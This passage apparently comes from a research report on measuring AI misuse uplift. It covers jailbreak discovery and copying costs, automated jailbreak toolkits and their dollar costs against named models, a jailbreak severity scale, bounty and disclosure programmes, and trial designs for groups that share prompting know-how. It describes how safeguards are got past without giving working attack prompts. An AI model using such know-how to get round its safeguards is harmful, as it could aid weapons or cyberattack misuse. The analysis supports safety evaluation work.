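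The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. This may be too optimistic if copying is easy, because people who would never have spent weeks looking for a technique might try one that takes half an hour. More attempts would bring the risk to the threshold sooner. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative. For copying, that would mean assuming little effort to evade safeguards and more attempts from the day a technique becomes public.

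### What expert hours measure

Most measurements of how hard it is to evade safeguards concern the effort of finding a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. Experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse from the earlier model, and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The jailbreaks worked on 98% and 89% of requests respectively.

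The expert spent the 10 minutes on the earlier model mostly finding and applying a technique that was already public, and the seven hours on the later model developing a new jailbreak. The comparison is good evidence that the later model's safeguards were stronger, but it doesn't show how long a second person would need to reuse the new jailbreak, which might also be about 10 minutes.

Other comparisons by the UK AI Security Institute show that the effort depends heavily on the model and the subject.

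| Comparison | Less expert time | More expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | At least ten times as long |
| One model, different subjects | 10 minutes for a non-biological subject | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It expected a novice to take far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. It also cautioned that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since an answer can be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use.

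The two formulas can be used to estimate the effect of a 40-fold increase in discovery time. If copying takes half an hour and 100 people share the technique, raising the discovery time from 10 minutes to seven hours raises the average time per person from about 0.50 to 0.57 hours, or by 14%. But harder techniques are also less likely to be found. If each searcher becomes 40 times less likely to succeed, the chance that at least one of 200 people finds a technique falls from 87% to about 5%, and it would take 8,000 searchers to bring it back to 87%. Expert hours are therefore a useful guide to how soon a technique might appear and how large a community it would take to find one, but they are of little use for estimating how much time later users need.

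Automation makes the hours spent finding a jailbreak harder to interpret. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With a tool like that, computing time may replace much of the expert work needed to discover a jailbreak.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, later reported figures in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers built a toolkit that automatically combined known elements of jailbreaks, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

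$58 was enough for the researchers to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area they tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Developing an attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their toolkit would probably cost more than $14,000.

These are discovery costs, not market prices, and sharing had already lowered them somewhat. Some of the elements came from public forums and code repositories, where they could be found in about 15 minutes. Other people had already discovered these elements, so the attacker only had to combine them. The figures also assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

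FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), explains why the average cost per jailbreak can mislead. Suppose researchers spend $10,000 and find 200 jailbreaks, an average of $50 each. If the 200 are unrelated, an attacker could soon stumble on one. If they are all minor variants of one idea, an attacker has to find that idea first, which is harder. FAR.AI therefore separately estimated the cost of finding a single jailbreak, which may be all an attacker needs. A community can similarly overstate its discoveries by counting edited copies of one jailbreak separately.

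The high estimates for the two stronger models apply only to FAR.AI's toolkit. A few days after the leaderboard appeared, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, mentioned somebody else's universal jailbreak that had got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026). One would expect this when many people search in different ways.

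### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

When a new jailbreak appears, a developer has to decide how urgently to respond. Shortly after Fable 5's return in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with other companies. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score has four axes:

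- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Ease of weaponization corresponds roughly to the effort of copying a technique, since it is scored as if the attacker already has the instructions. Discoverability depends on the effort of finding the technique and on whether somebody has published it. A public technique gets the full score for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

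Publishing a technique can therefore raise its severity even though the model stays the same. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, and a confidential jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 2 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 7. If someone posts it on a public forum, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 11. If others then write instructions that anyone can follow, ease of weaponization may rise too. Whether the jailbreak reaches a higher severity level depends on how totals convert into levels.

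Changes outside the model can also lower the score. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe if it had revealed the flaw before any other tool could. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would bring no capability gain. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, even if it is public and easy to use.

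The total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise it, for example if the developer can't fix the weakness soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others, but they can't lower it. This rule is useful because a confidential technique might not stay confidential, and a low discoverability score could otherwise make a developer complacent.

The scale may underrate the harm that communities can do by bringing a technique to many novices, because it gives the highest scores for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts. A modest gain for each of 10,000 novices could do more harm than a large gain for one expert. The breadth axis doesn't capture this, because it counts tasks rather than users. The other two axes reflect how easily novices could obtain and use the technique, but not how many would want to.

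### Patches, bounties and the Fable 5 suspension

Patches limit how many people can use a technique, but only if the developer finds out about it quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a round-the-clock rapid-response programme. OpenAI also retests its safeguards against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Without such tests, an update could make an old technique work again, and anyone who had saved it could reuse it with almost no effort. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

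Bounties pay people to report jailbreaks to the developer instead of selling or publishing them. A bounty may have to be large to attract a seller. If 100 customers would each pay $200 for access to a technique, the seller can earn $20,000, so a bounty of a few hundred dollars can't compete. But the ease of copying also helps the developer, who can pose as a customer and buy one copy for $200. In the example safety case, the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price is low enough for a novice to afford. Sellers can protect themselves by vetting customers, but this will leave them with fewer customers.

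Responses can be much more drastic, as the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 shows. US Commerce Department export controls barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

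The Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the capability gain was close to zero and the jailbreak would score very low on the draft scale. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government had not given the company a detailed written explanation.

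Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. DW reported that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The suspension had cut off legitimate users and did not address the other models that could find the same flaws. The classifier was a much narrower measure, although some legitimate users still had requests refused.

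After the suspension, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it better than most such channels. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. But the channel pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks of one model.

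Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain mainly that researchers often have nowhere safe to report the jailbreaks they find. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability-reporting programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google says such problems need long-term work, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave respond that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

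OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must apply and sign NDAs. The NDAs forbid participants to disclose their findings without permission, and Anthropic's applies even after a fix. Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working technique before a patch could give it to thousands of people. But it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. If participants may not, the technique may stop working on one model while people continue to use it on others.

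Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish, and have an incentive to play down the results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on one that has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. It would inform all affected developers at the same time, arrange a limited embargo while they worked on a fix, and publish statistics on how long fixes took. Those statistics would help estimate n, the number of people who can use a technique before it stops working.

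Their proposals would do much less for open-weight models, since developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. The number of people using a technique on those copies can grow indefinitely, and as it does, the average cost per person approaches the cost of copying the technique.

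## Whether single-user tests understate the risk

Once someone has found a jailbreak, other people can reuse it cheaply, and participants in a single-user trial have nobody to copy from. It doesn't follow that these trials understate the risk. A jailbreak is worth little to someone who can't use the answer, and a developer can draw on other tests as well. The argument needs five premises:

1. What people get out of a model depends on their prompting know-how, and not only on having access.
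2. People can pass this know-how on.
3. Trial participants have less of it than members of a community.
4. No other part of a risk assessment covers the difference.
5. The difference is large enough to change a decision.

The conclusion holds only if all of these are true, and they can all be true for one kind of task and attacker but not for another.

### Does know-how change results?

The best evidence that single-user tests understate the risk comes from the on-screen biology trial. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology questions, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models scored 42%, while the best model alone scored 60.5%. Someone who knew which model to pick and when to trust it could have closed the gap without learning any biology. When tested alone, the models received only a plain statement of each question, so better prompts might have raised their scores further.

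Active Site's laboratory trial is harder to reconcile with this, because participants who used models more were not clearly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that these participants may have lacked prompting expertise, but the result is also what we would expect if prompting skill made no difference to laboratory work.

Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and between the second and eighth weeks they became less convinced that the models were helping. Over the same period, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped them. These opinions don't show whether the models had little to offer in the lab or whether people practising alone never discovered how to get more out of them. A good adviser might have helped, but only in the second case.

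Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. In an on-screen test, the model's answer can be the finished product, so a better answer means a better result. Laboratory results also depend on how well a person carries out the model's instructions, since someone can contaminate the cells even when the instructions are perfect.

There is more direct evidence that how a person asks affects whether a model refuses. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) launched a benchmark of how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism. In the pilot, testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The requests stated an openly harmful purpose, a benign purpose or no purpose. The models complied 17% of the time when the purpose was openly harmful, and 42% of the time when testers changed it to a benign one but kept the technical content the same.

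Most people with terrorist aims would think to hide them, so they would hardly need a community to teach them this trick. The 25-point difference is therefore better evidence that phrasing matters than that shared advice matters. But the testers asked each question only once, used no jailbreaks and did not try again after a refusal, so a skilled user could probably have got well beyond 42%.

The pilot results also suggest that advice on getting around refusals would be most useful for topics such as explosives, where the models refused about 80% of requests. It would be less useful for operational security and some kinds of planning, where the models complied with about two-thirds of requests and a beginner could often get an answer by asking. The pilot did not test whether a novice could act on the answers, so compliance rates measure only part of uplift.

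### Can people pass it on?

Terrorism researchers had a similar debate in the 2000s about whether the internet could replace training camps. Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*, examined the training material on jihadist websites and how people used it. The largest collection of manuals contained about 300 Arabic documents, totalling some 10,000 pages. Stenersen nevertheless concluded that the internet was a "resource bank" maintained by sympathisers, and that Al Qaeda was making little organised effort to train anyone through it.

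The forums were poor places to learn. Only about 4% of the threads on one large forum were in its section on equipment and preparation. The members who answered questions as "experts" seldom seemed to have practical experience, and the questions were so basic that it was easy to gain that status. People compiled manuals on subjects they did not understand. Mistakes went uncorrected because other members often knew no better, and members tended to praise training material whatever its quality.

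Al Qaeda on the Arabian Peninsula tried to teach online in 2004, after a worsening security situation in Saudi Arabia had made ordinary training difficult. It published a training magazine and invited readers to send in questions. Stenersen found no other influential jihadist group that had copied the idea. She also cites the terrorism researcher Petter Nesser, who found only one possible case of a European cell that had developed its abilities entirely online. She thought the online material was better described as a "pre-school of jihad" than a "university", because people used it to learn the basics before they trained in person.

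Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, uses two ancient Greek terms to explain the limits of manuals. Techne is technical knowledge that a person can write down as explicit steps, while métis is practical knowledge that comes from experience. Kenney argues that the internet spreads techne well and métis badly, which may be why jihadist groups had made so little use of it for training.

The National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), an article on Kenney's fieldwork in Britain and Spain, reports that the doctors behind the failed 2007 car bombings in London and Glasgow were well educated but lacked the bomb-making skills of the petty criminals who had attacked London's transport system two years earlier. Métis also depends on the setting. Two of the 11 September hijackers had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, yet struggled to rent an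 apartment in California. Militants who practise to gain métis also risk attracting police attention.

In these terms a jailbreak is techne, while knowing how to rescue a conversation that has gone wrong is closer to métis. But prompting is much easier to practise than bomb-making. Someone who copies a jailbreak finds out within seconds, at no physical risk, whether the model still refuses. Mistakes of the kind that survived on jihadist forums should therefore not last long in a jailbreak thread. A provider may notice the practice and ban the account, but not if the user runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

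Quick feedback of this kind shows only whether the model answered, not whether the answer is right, and here a forum of beginners is in much the same position as the ones Stenersen studied. Users may also not know what helped them. In the on-screen trial, Zhang and colleagues found signs that models improved results mainly by correcting major errors, but only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help, while 35% chose explanations of concepts. People like these could give sincere advice that leaves out what helped them.

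The laboratory trial also provides some evidence against Kenney's pessimism. More than half of the participants without models grew human cells, although nobody had shown them how. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer, because people have traditionally learned sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Participants could also watch demonstrations on YouTube. In January 2007, Stenersen found only 27 instructional videos made at least partly by militants or their supporters, though she already considered video better than text for teaching practical skills.

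This doesn't refute Kenney, because the participants went beyond reading and practised for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, where they could try as often as they liked. But it does suggest that a learner with somewhere safe to practise may not need a teacher, and anyone with a chatbot can practise prompting.

Groups can also teach what manuals can't. Kenney's later work, *A Community of True Believers* (2020), treats al-Muhajiroun, a banned activist network in Britain, as a "community of practice", a group whose members learn by taking part in a shared activity. Boko Haram's trainers and AI units are more like this than like a forum. The premise therefore holds for getting past refusals and choosing a model, since even strangers can pass on that knowledge. It probably also holds for getting good answers where there is coaching. The evidence that it holds for judging answers is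 weak, except where someone in the group already knows the subject.

### Do communities know more than trial participants?

Single-user tests may not understate the risk, because trial participants had some advantages over real attackers. Active Site's participants had taken a course and had no safety classifiers to get past, and some in the on-screen trial had experience in prompt engineering. Many conversations on cybercrime forums showed no technical knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use. An average forum member might well do worse than an average trial participant.

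The relevant comparison is the best help a person can reach, not the average member's skill. Someone preparing an attack can ignore most of a forum and copy its best contributor, and an armed group can let its most skilled member do all the prompting. For participants who could not ask anyone for help, the best available was whatever they could find online.

Participants also had less reason than an attacker to look for better methods. In the on-screen trial, most people who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. Active Site also paid by the hour, and did not let participants study for the tasks outside the sessions. These rules make sense in an experiment, but a committed attacker would keep working on the problem outside set hours.

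A harder objection is that forum members who do well with AI often know more about other things too. Hughes and colleagues found that most of those who reported benefits could already program. If such people outperform trial participants, their prompting know-how may explain little of the difference. Isolating its effect would require giving similar people different amounts of prompting know-how, and none of the three large trials from 2026 did this.

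Hong and colleagues expect novices to get more help from models as they become more familiar with them, so part of the gap may also close by itself. A trial from the summer of 2025 may therefore understate what a novice could do today, even without help from a community. Repeating the trial with new participants would correct for that but would still leave out the advice people get by asking others.

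So single-user tests very likely understate the risk from a beginner in a group with a good coach. It is doubtful that they understate the risk from a beginner who only reads public forums, since Active Site's participants could read those forums too.

### Do other tests already give an upper bound?

A developer can reply that it doesn't depend on novices to discover what a model can do. It can also run trials without safeguards, hire expert testers and score the model without a human user. If the model looks safe in these tests, and each test sets an upper limit on the risk, the know-how that novices lack can't make it dangerous. The table shows how far each test sets such a limit for the four parts of prompting know-how.

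| Part of know-how | Trial without safeguards | Expert testers | Score of the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past refusals | Yes, if refusal training is off as well as the classifiers | Only for attackers who search no harder or better than the testers | Only if the model doesn't refuse during the test |
| Getting accurate, usable answers | No, this depends on the participants | Largely, for the tasks they try | No, better prompts might raise the score |
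| Choosing a model | Only if researchers choose the best one for the participants | Yes, if they compare models | Yes, if researchers test every model and use the best score |
| Judging answers | No | Yes, but the limit may be far too high for novices | Only for someone who would do best by copying the answer |

One strength of the Active Site trial is that it ran without safeguards, so participants didn't need to know how to get around them, which is what forums teach best. Participants still had to supply the rest of the know-how themselves, which is one reason Hong and colleagues don't present their result as a worst case. They also mention tools built on top of models, such as software that automates laboratory work, which a novice might get from someone else.

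Tests with expert users may overestimate how much a novice would get out of the same model, because experts know the technical terms, notice wrong answers and know what to ask next. The same tests may also underestimate users' ability to get past refusals, because a large community can search for working prompts for longer than a red team and may include someone better at finding them.

The scores of models tested alone depend on how the researchers obtained them, so they are not an objective limit on what people can achieve with those models. On the long virology task, Zhang and colleagues scored every refusal as zero, so the average understates what someone with a working jailbreak could have got. People can also add something of their own, as the novices may have done on Humanity's Last Exam.

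Even a good upper bound helps only if the developer acts on it. Many models' scores on biology tests are high enough to suggest a serious danger if taken at face value. The laboratory trial attracted interest because its results suggest that the scores exaggerate what novices can do. Before the trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% of participants without models and 27% of those with models to complete the core tasks, but fewer than 7% of either group did.

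A developer might reasonably use this result to discount a high test score. But its estimate would then rest on what those novices managed with the know-how they had, and the score would no longer serve as an upper bound. The developer therefore couldn't also cite the score as evidence that it had allowed for skilled users. If it instead treats the high score as its estimate of the risk, it covers most of the gap for written tasks, but it may restrict a model that few novices could misuse.

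How much single-user tests understate the risk depends on the assessment. Existing tests can cover refusals fairly well and the choice of model easily. They are weakest at measuring how much a novice would improve with good coaching. A coached novice's result would lie somewhere between an uncoached novice's and an expert's.

### Would the difference change a decision?

Trials with novices affect decisions. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials contributed to the stricter safety designation it gave Claude Opus 4. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4's uplift ratio would have matched Opus 4's if know-how had raised it by half. The designation did not depend on this ratio alone, but the comparison suggests roughly how large a gap could matter.

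Whether shared know-how changes a model's test result depends on how far its single-user uplift is below the threshold. Gupta and colleagues use a threshold of 10 points. If shared know-how adds 4 points, a model with a single-user uplift of 7 points rises to 11 and crosses the threshold. The result doesn't change for a model with an uplift of 2 points, which stays below the threshold, or 15 points, which is already above it.

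Communities also help people who have no AI, and this can make the model's contribution smaller. For example, a person working alone might succeed 10% of the time without a model and 25% with one. In a community that shares scripts, materials and advice on the task, the same person might succeed 30% of the time without a model and 40% with a model and shared prompting know-how. The community member is more dangerous, but the uplift from the model has fallen from 15 percentage points to 10, so a single-user trial would overstate the model's uplift in the community.

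The numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic, since beginners in cybercrime and Boko Haram's fighters both had plenty of help before AI. A police force may care mainly about the total danger from such a community, while a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the model adds to that danger.

Open-weight models give another reason to doubt that single-user tests understate the risk. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that one company's strong safeguards don't make society safer if other companies neglect theirs. In the pilot of the counter-terrorism benchmark, two open-weight models whose safeguards other people had deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If a group can do everything it wants with a model like that, a new jailbreak for Claude doesn't add to the danger.

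But an open-weight substitute may be less capable than a jailbroken model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, shortly before its developer released the parameters. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. A jailbreak for a better model would still be useful for attacks that need the later steps.

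Open-weight models also don't replace prompting know-how other than jailbreaks. In the simple formula by Jahani and colleagues, differences in user skill matter more with a weaker model. A group that switches to a weaker open model would have less use for jailbreaks and more use for advice on getting good answers. Tech Against Terrorism does not want a ban on open models, but argues for action on how they are distributed and evaluated. That would address open models directly, which better uplift trials of closed models can't do.

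Defenders also benefit when people share know-how in public. Developers can read the same forums and block popular jailbreaks, and the risk of being watched makes members more careful about what they post. Stenersen found that members of jihadist forums discouraged each other from asking how to join the fighting after the authorities tracked down and arrested several people. One online instructor promised to teach only what the enemy had known for more than 20 years. Monitoring can thus keep the most useful knowledge out of public view and away from the beginners who would need it most.

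Private groups give much less warning, but they still give some. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that when it detects misuse it can block related accounts as well as the offending one, which could seriously disrupt a group whose members share accounts. But no single organisation sees all the signs. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, points out that companies have data on suspicious users, intelligence agencies have classified reports, and researchers have interviews like Juelich's. She proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine this information. Until something like it exists, a developer may not learn that a group is being trained to use its model.

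This premise has the least evidence of the five. It is most plausible when a private group uses a capable closed model for computer-based work at which people without AI rarely succeed. It is least plausible when someone reads a public forum and then attempts laboratory work, because the jailbreaks may have stopped working and the hardest steps don't depend on prompting.

### Testing trained groups and keeping the single-user trial

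Juelich thinks testers should already be taking organised users into account. HSToday quotes her call to test AI systems "against trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". Her interviews are good evidence that such groups exist and that refusals did not always stop them, but they are not good evidence of how much uplift the groups gained. Some of what the group asked for was general information that a model would give anyone.

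Her recommendation doesn't depend on all five premises, though, because it mainly concerns safeguards. A developer can find out whether a trained group gets dangerous answers without knowing how much those answers would help. This test needs no control group, and the testers are meant to share what they learn, so sharing doesn't introduce error. A tester with one account and nobody to ask after a refusal can't show whether the safeguards would stop the kind of group Juelich describes.

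A single-user test could make some safeguards look much stronger than they would be against an organised group. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers could deter attackers better than refusals, because users recognise a refusal and look for a way around it. A lone novice might follow a misleading answer for weeks, but a group whose members put the same question to several models and compared the replies would be more likely to notice that something was wrong.

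There is a strong case for keeping single-user trials to measure uplift. When participants work alone, a difference between those with and without the model comes from the model or from chance, and each person counts as a separate result. A group's result also depends on its most skilled member, how well its members cooperate and what they already knew. Two developers who tested different groups could get different results from identical models, and a developer that wanted a reassuring result could pick a group unskilled at prompting.

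Single-user trials are also easier to repeat. If researchers give the same tasks to similar people each time a new model comes out, they can see whether the model has become more helpful. If participants had a community's help, researchers couldn't easily tell whether the model or the advice had improved. Some attackers also work alone, without a coach or trusted contacts. A single-user trial has roughly the right design for them, and adding a community's help would overstate the risk.

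A risk assessment could include both kinds of test, with the single-user figure labelled as the uplift for a lone novice and a separate result showing how well the safeguards held up against a trained group. A developer that publishes only the single-user figure should at least say what kind of attacker it applies to.

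## How an evaluation could test groups that share what they learn

An evaluation needs four groups of participants to measure how much sharing adds to uplift, because a community may also help people who have no AI model. In a two-by-two design, participants work either alone or with a community's help, and half of those in each condition can use the model. The success rates below are invented.

| | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
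|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| With a community | 9% | 18% | 9 points |

The extra uplift from sharing is the difference between the two uplifts:

(18 − 9) − (8 − 5) = 6 points

A researcher who compared only people who had both the model and the community with people who had neither would find a gain of 13 points. The model alone adds 3 points, the community alone adds 4, and having the two together adds another 6. Attributing all 13 points to the model would overstate its effect by the 4 points that the community would have provided anyway.

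The extra uplift can also be negative. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a two-by-two trial on harmless work, in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. If a model can replace a colleague, people who already have a colleague may gain less from the model. The trial tested teamwork in general rather than shared prompting know-how, but it shows that a two-by-two design is practical with hundreds of people.

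Whether sharing appears to increase or reduce uplift can depend on how researchers measure it. Suppose the model raises success from 5% to 10% for people working alone and from 20% to 28% for people in a community. Uplift measured as a difference is 3 percentage points higher in the community (8 versus 5), but uplift measured as a ratio is lower (1.4 versus 2). Researchers should therefore choose the measure before they see the data.

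### How many people it takes

The extra uplift is hard to measure because it combines four success rates, each with its own random error. It is an interaction, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises that detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect. With the success rates in the table, a trial would need about 760 people in each group, or 3,050 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 6 points at the usual 5% significance level. At the stricter 0.5% level that the guidelines recommend for new claims about AI's effects, the total would be about 5,200.

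Few uplift studies come close to this size. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the researchers who ran them, and the median sample was 110 people. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable participants. At that rate, researchers would have to invite about 40,000 people to run a trial with 3,050 participants.

Researchers can use fewer participants if they score partial progress, which usually gives more information than a pass or a fail. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate measures of finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. These would also show where advice helped, since tips on prompting might improve a person's plan without improving their lab work.

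Evaluators can also leave out the groups without a model if the advice is purely about prompting, since it can't help people who have no model to prompt. The extra uplift is then the difference in success rate between model users who have the advice and model users who don't. If the advice raised that rate from 8% to 14%, about 420 people in each of the two groups would be enough to detect the difference. Real advice tends to mix prompting with facts about the task, though, so a careful team would still give it to some people without a model to see whether it helped them.

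Researchers could supply the "community" in four ways. Only one of them has a real precedent in misuse research.

| Design | What it estimates | Status for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Participants briefed with collected advice | The effect of know-how that people can write down | Proposal |
| Teams that may talk | The model's uplift for a cooperating group | Run, but without lone participants for comparison |
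| Chains in which each person leaves notes for the next | How fast know-how builds up | Proposal; run with video games |
| Simulated populations of users | How results might change with community size, sharing and patches | Proposal; researchers have simulated only parts of it |

### Briefing participants with collected advice

The simplest design is a small change to an ordinary single-user trial. Researchers collect advice from forums and other sources, test it, and put what still works into a pack. All participants can use the model and work alone, but only a randomly chosen half receive the pack. The others could get an equally long text on an unrelated subject, so that both halves spend the same time reading.

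This design is relatively cheap, and each participant still counts as an independent result. It also addresses a problem described by an expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed. Studies measure how well people use AI now, but a developer may want to know how well they would use it a few years after a release, once they are much more skilled. A pack gives participants some of that skill in advance, although it can't include techniques that nobody has found yet.

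The result depends heavily on who writes the pack. A good editor could produce something far better than a newcomer would find on a forum, where useful advice is mixed with advice that no longer works. Researchers could test both an edited pack and a raw sample of posts, and treat the difference in results as the value of the editing. That difference is worth measuring because sorting good advice from bad is part of what experienced members do for beginners.

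A pack can't answer questions, so a test that uses one would still miss the kind of help that armed groups get from trainers. A variant could give participants a coach who may discuss their prompts but not the task. Coaches will find this rule hard to follow because they often can't explain why a prompt failed without describing a good answer. Researchers would have to read the coaching conversations and record how often coaches gave advice about the task.

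Training is common in uplift studies, but researchers have rarely tried to measure its effect. Everyone in Active Site's laboratory trial took the same course in using language models, so the trial can't show what the course added. Measuring that would require giving some participants the model without the course.

### Teams that may talk

In the team design, participants can exchange prompts, compare answers and help each other after a refusal. Researchers form the teams and then randomly assign whole teams to work with or without the model. If they assigned individuals within a team, members with the model could help those without it, a spillover that present trials prevent by keeping participants apart. The general rule in the guidelines is that researchers should randomise whole groups within which people influence each other.

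Teams must still not talk to each other. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested staggered schedules and restricted laptops to prevent leaks. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, so that participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers could exclude their data.

Because teammates copy from each other, a sample of teams counts for less than its headcount. The design effect expresses how much larger the sample has to be as a result:

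Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in a team and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that lies between teams rather than within them. At ρ = 0, teammates' results are no more alike than those of people in different teams, and at ρ = 1, everyone in a team gets the same result. With teams of five and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so 150 people give about as much information as 83 independent participants.

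| Teams | People | Design effect (ρ = 0.2) | Independent people they count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 teams of 5 | 150 | 1.8 | 83 |
| 30 teams of 20 | 600 | 4.8 | 125 |
| 60 teams of 5 | 300 | 1.8 | 167 |

Recruiting more teams is therefore much better than making the teams bigger. If both community groups in the two-by-two example worked in teams of five with ρ = 0.2, the trial would need about 4,650 people instead of 3,050.

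Researchers have to guess ρ before they start. Under the guidelines, researchers who study grouped participants should report ρ so that others can plan better. For prompting know-how, ρ could be well above 0.2 because techniques are easy to copy. It may also be higher in teams with the model than in teams without it, since only the teams with the model have jailbreaks to copy.

*Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) describes an experiment on harmless work with 435 professionals and students in 122 teams of three to five. Researchers randomly gave each team no AI, one shared ChatGPT access point, or one for every member. A misuse study could use the same three conditions to compare a group in which one member does all the prompting, much as Boko Haram's AI units do for their fighters, with a group in which everyone prompts.

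### RAND's teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, is the precedent for the team design. It tested whether the language models of summer 2023 helped teams plan a biological attack. The main comparison had 12 teams of three, each ideally with a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models.

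The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write a plan. Every team received a two-page introduction to using an AI assistant, which included guidance on prompting and jailbreaking. This was the closest the study came to a briefing with collected advice, but because every team received it, the study couldn't show what it added.

Four experts scored the plans' biological feasibility from 1 to 9, and four others scored their operational feasibility on the same scale. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so a plan had to score well on both to get a high combined score. Scores of 3 and 3 combine to 3, while scores of 5 and 1 combine to only 2.2.

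Teams with a model averaged 3.30 points and internet-only teams averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan was sound enough to be the basis for an attack. Several teams complained that one model refused too often to be useful, while the other was more forthcoming but needed more fact-checking.

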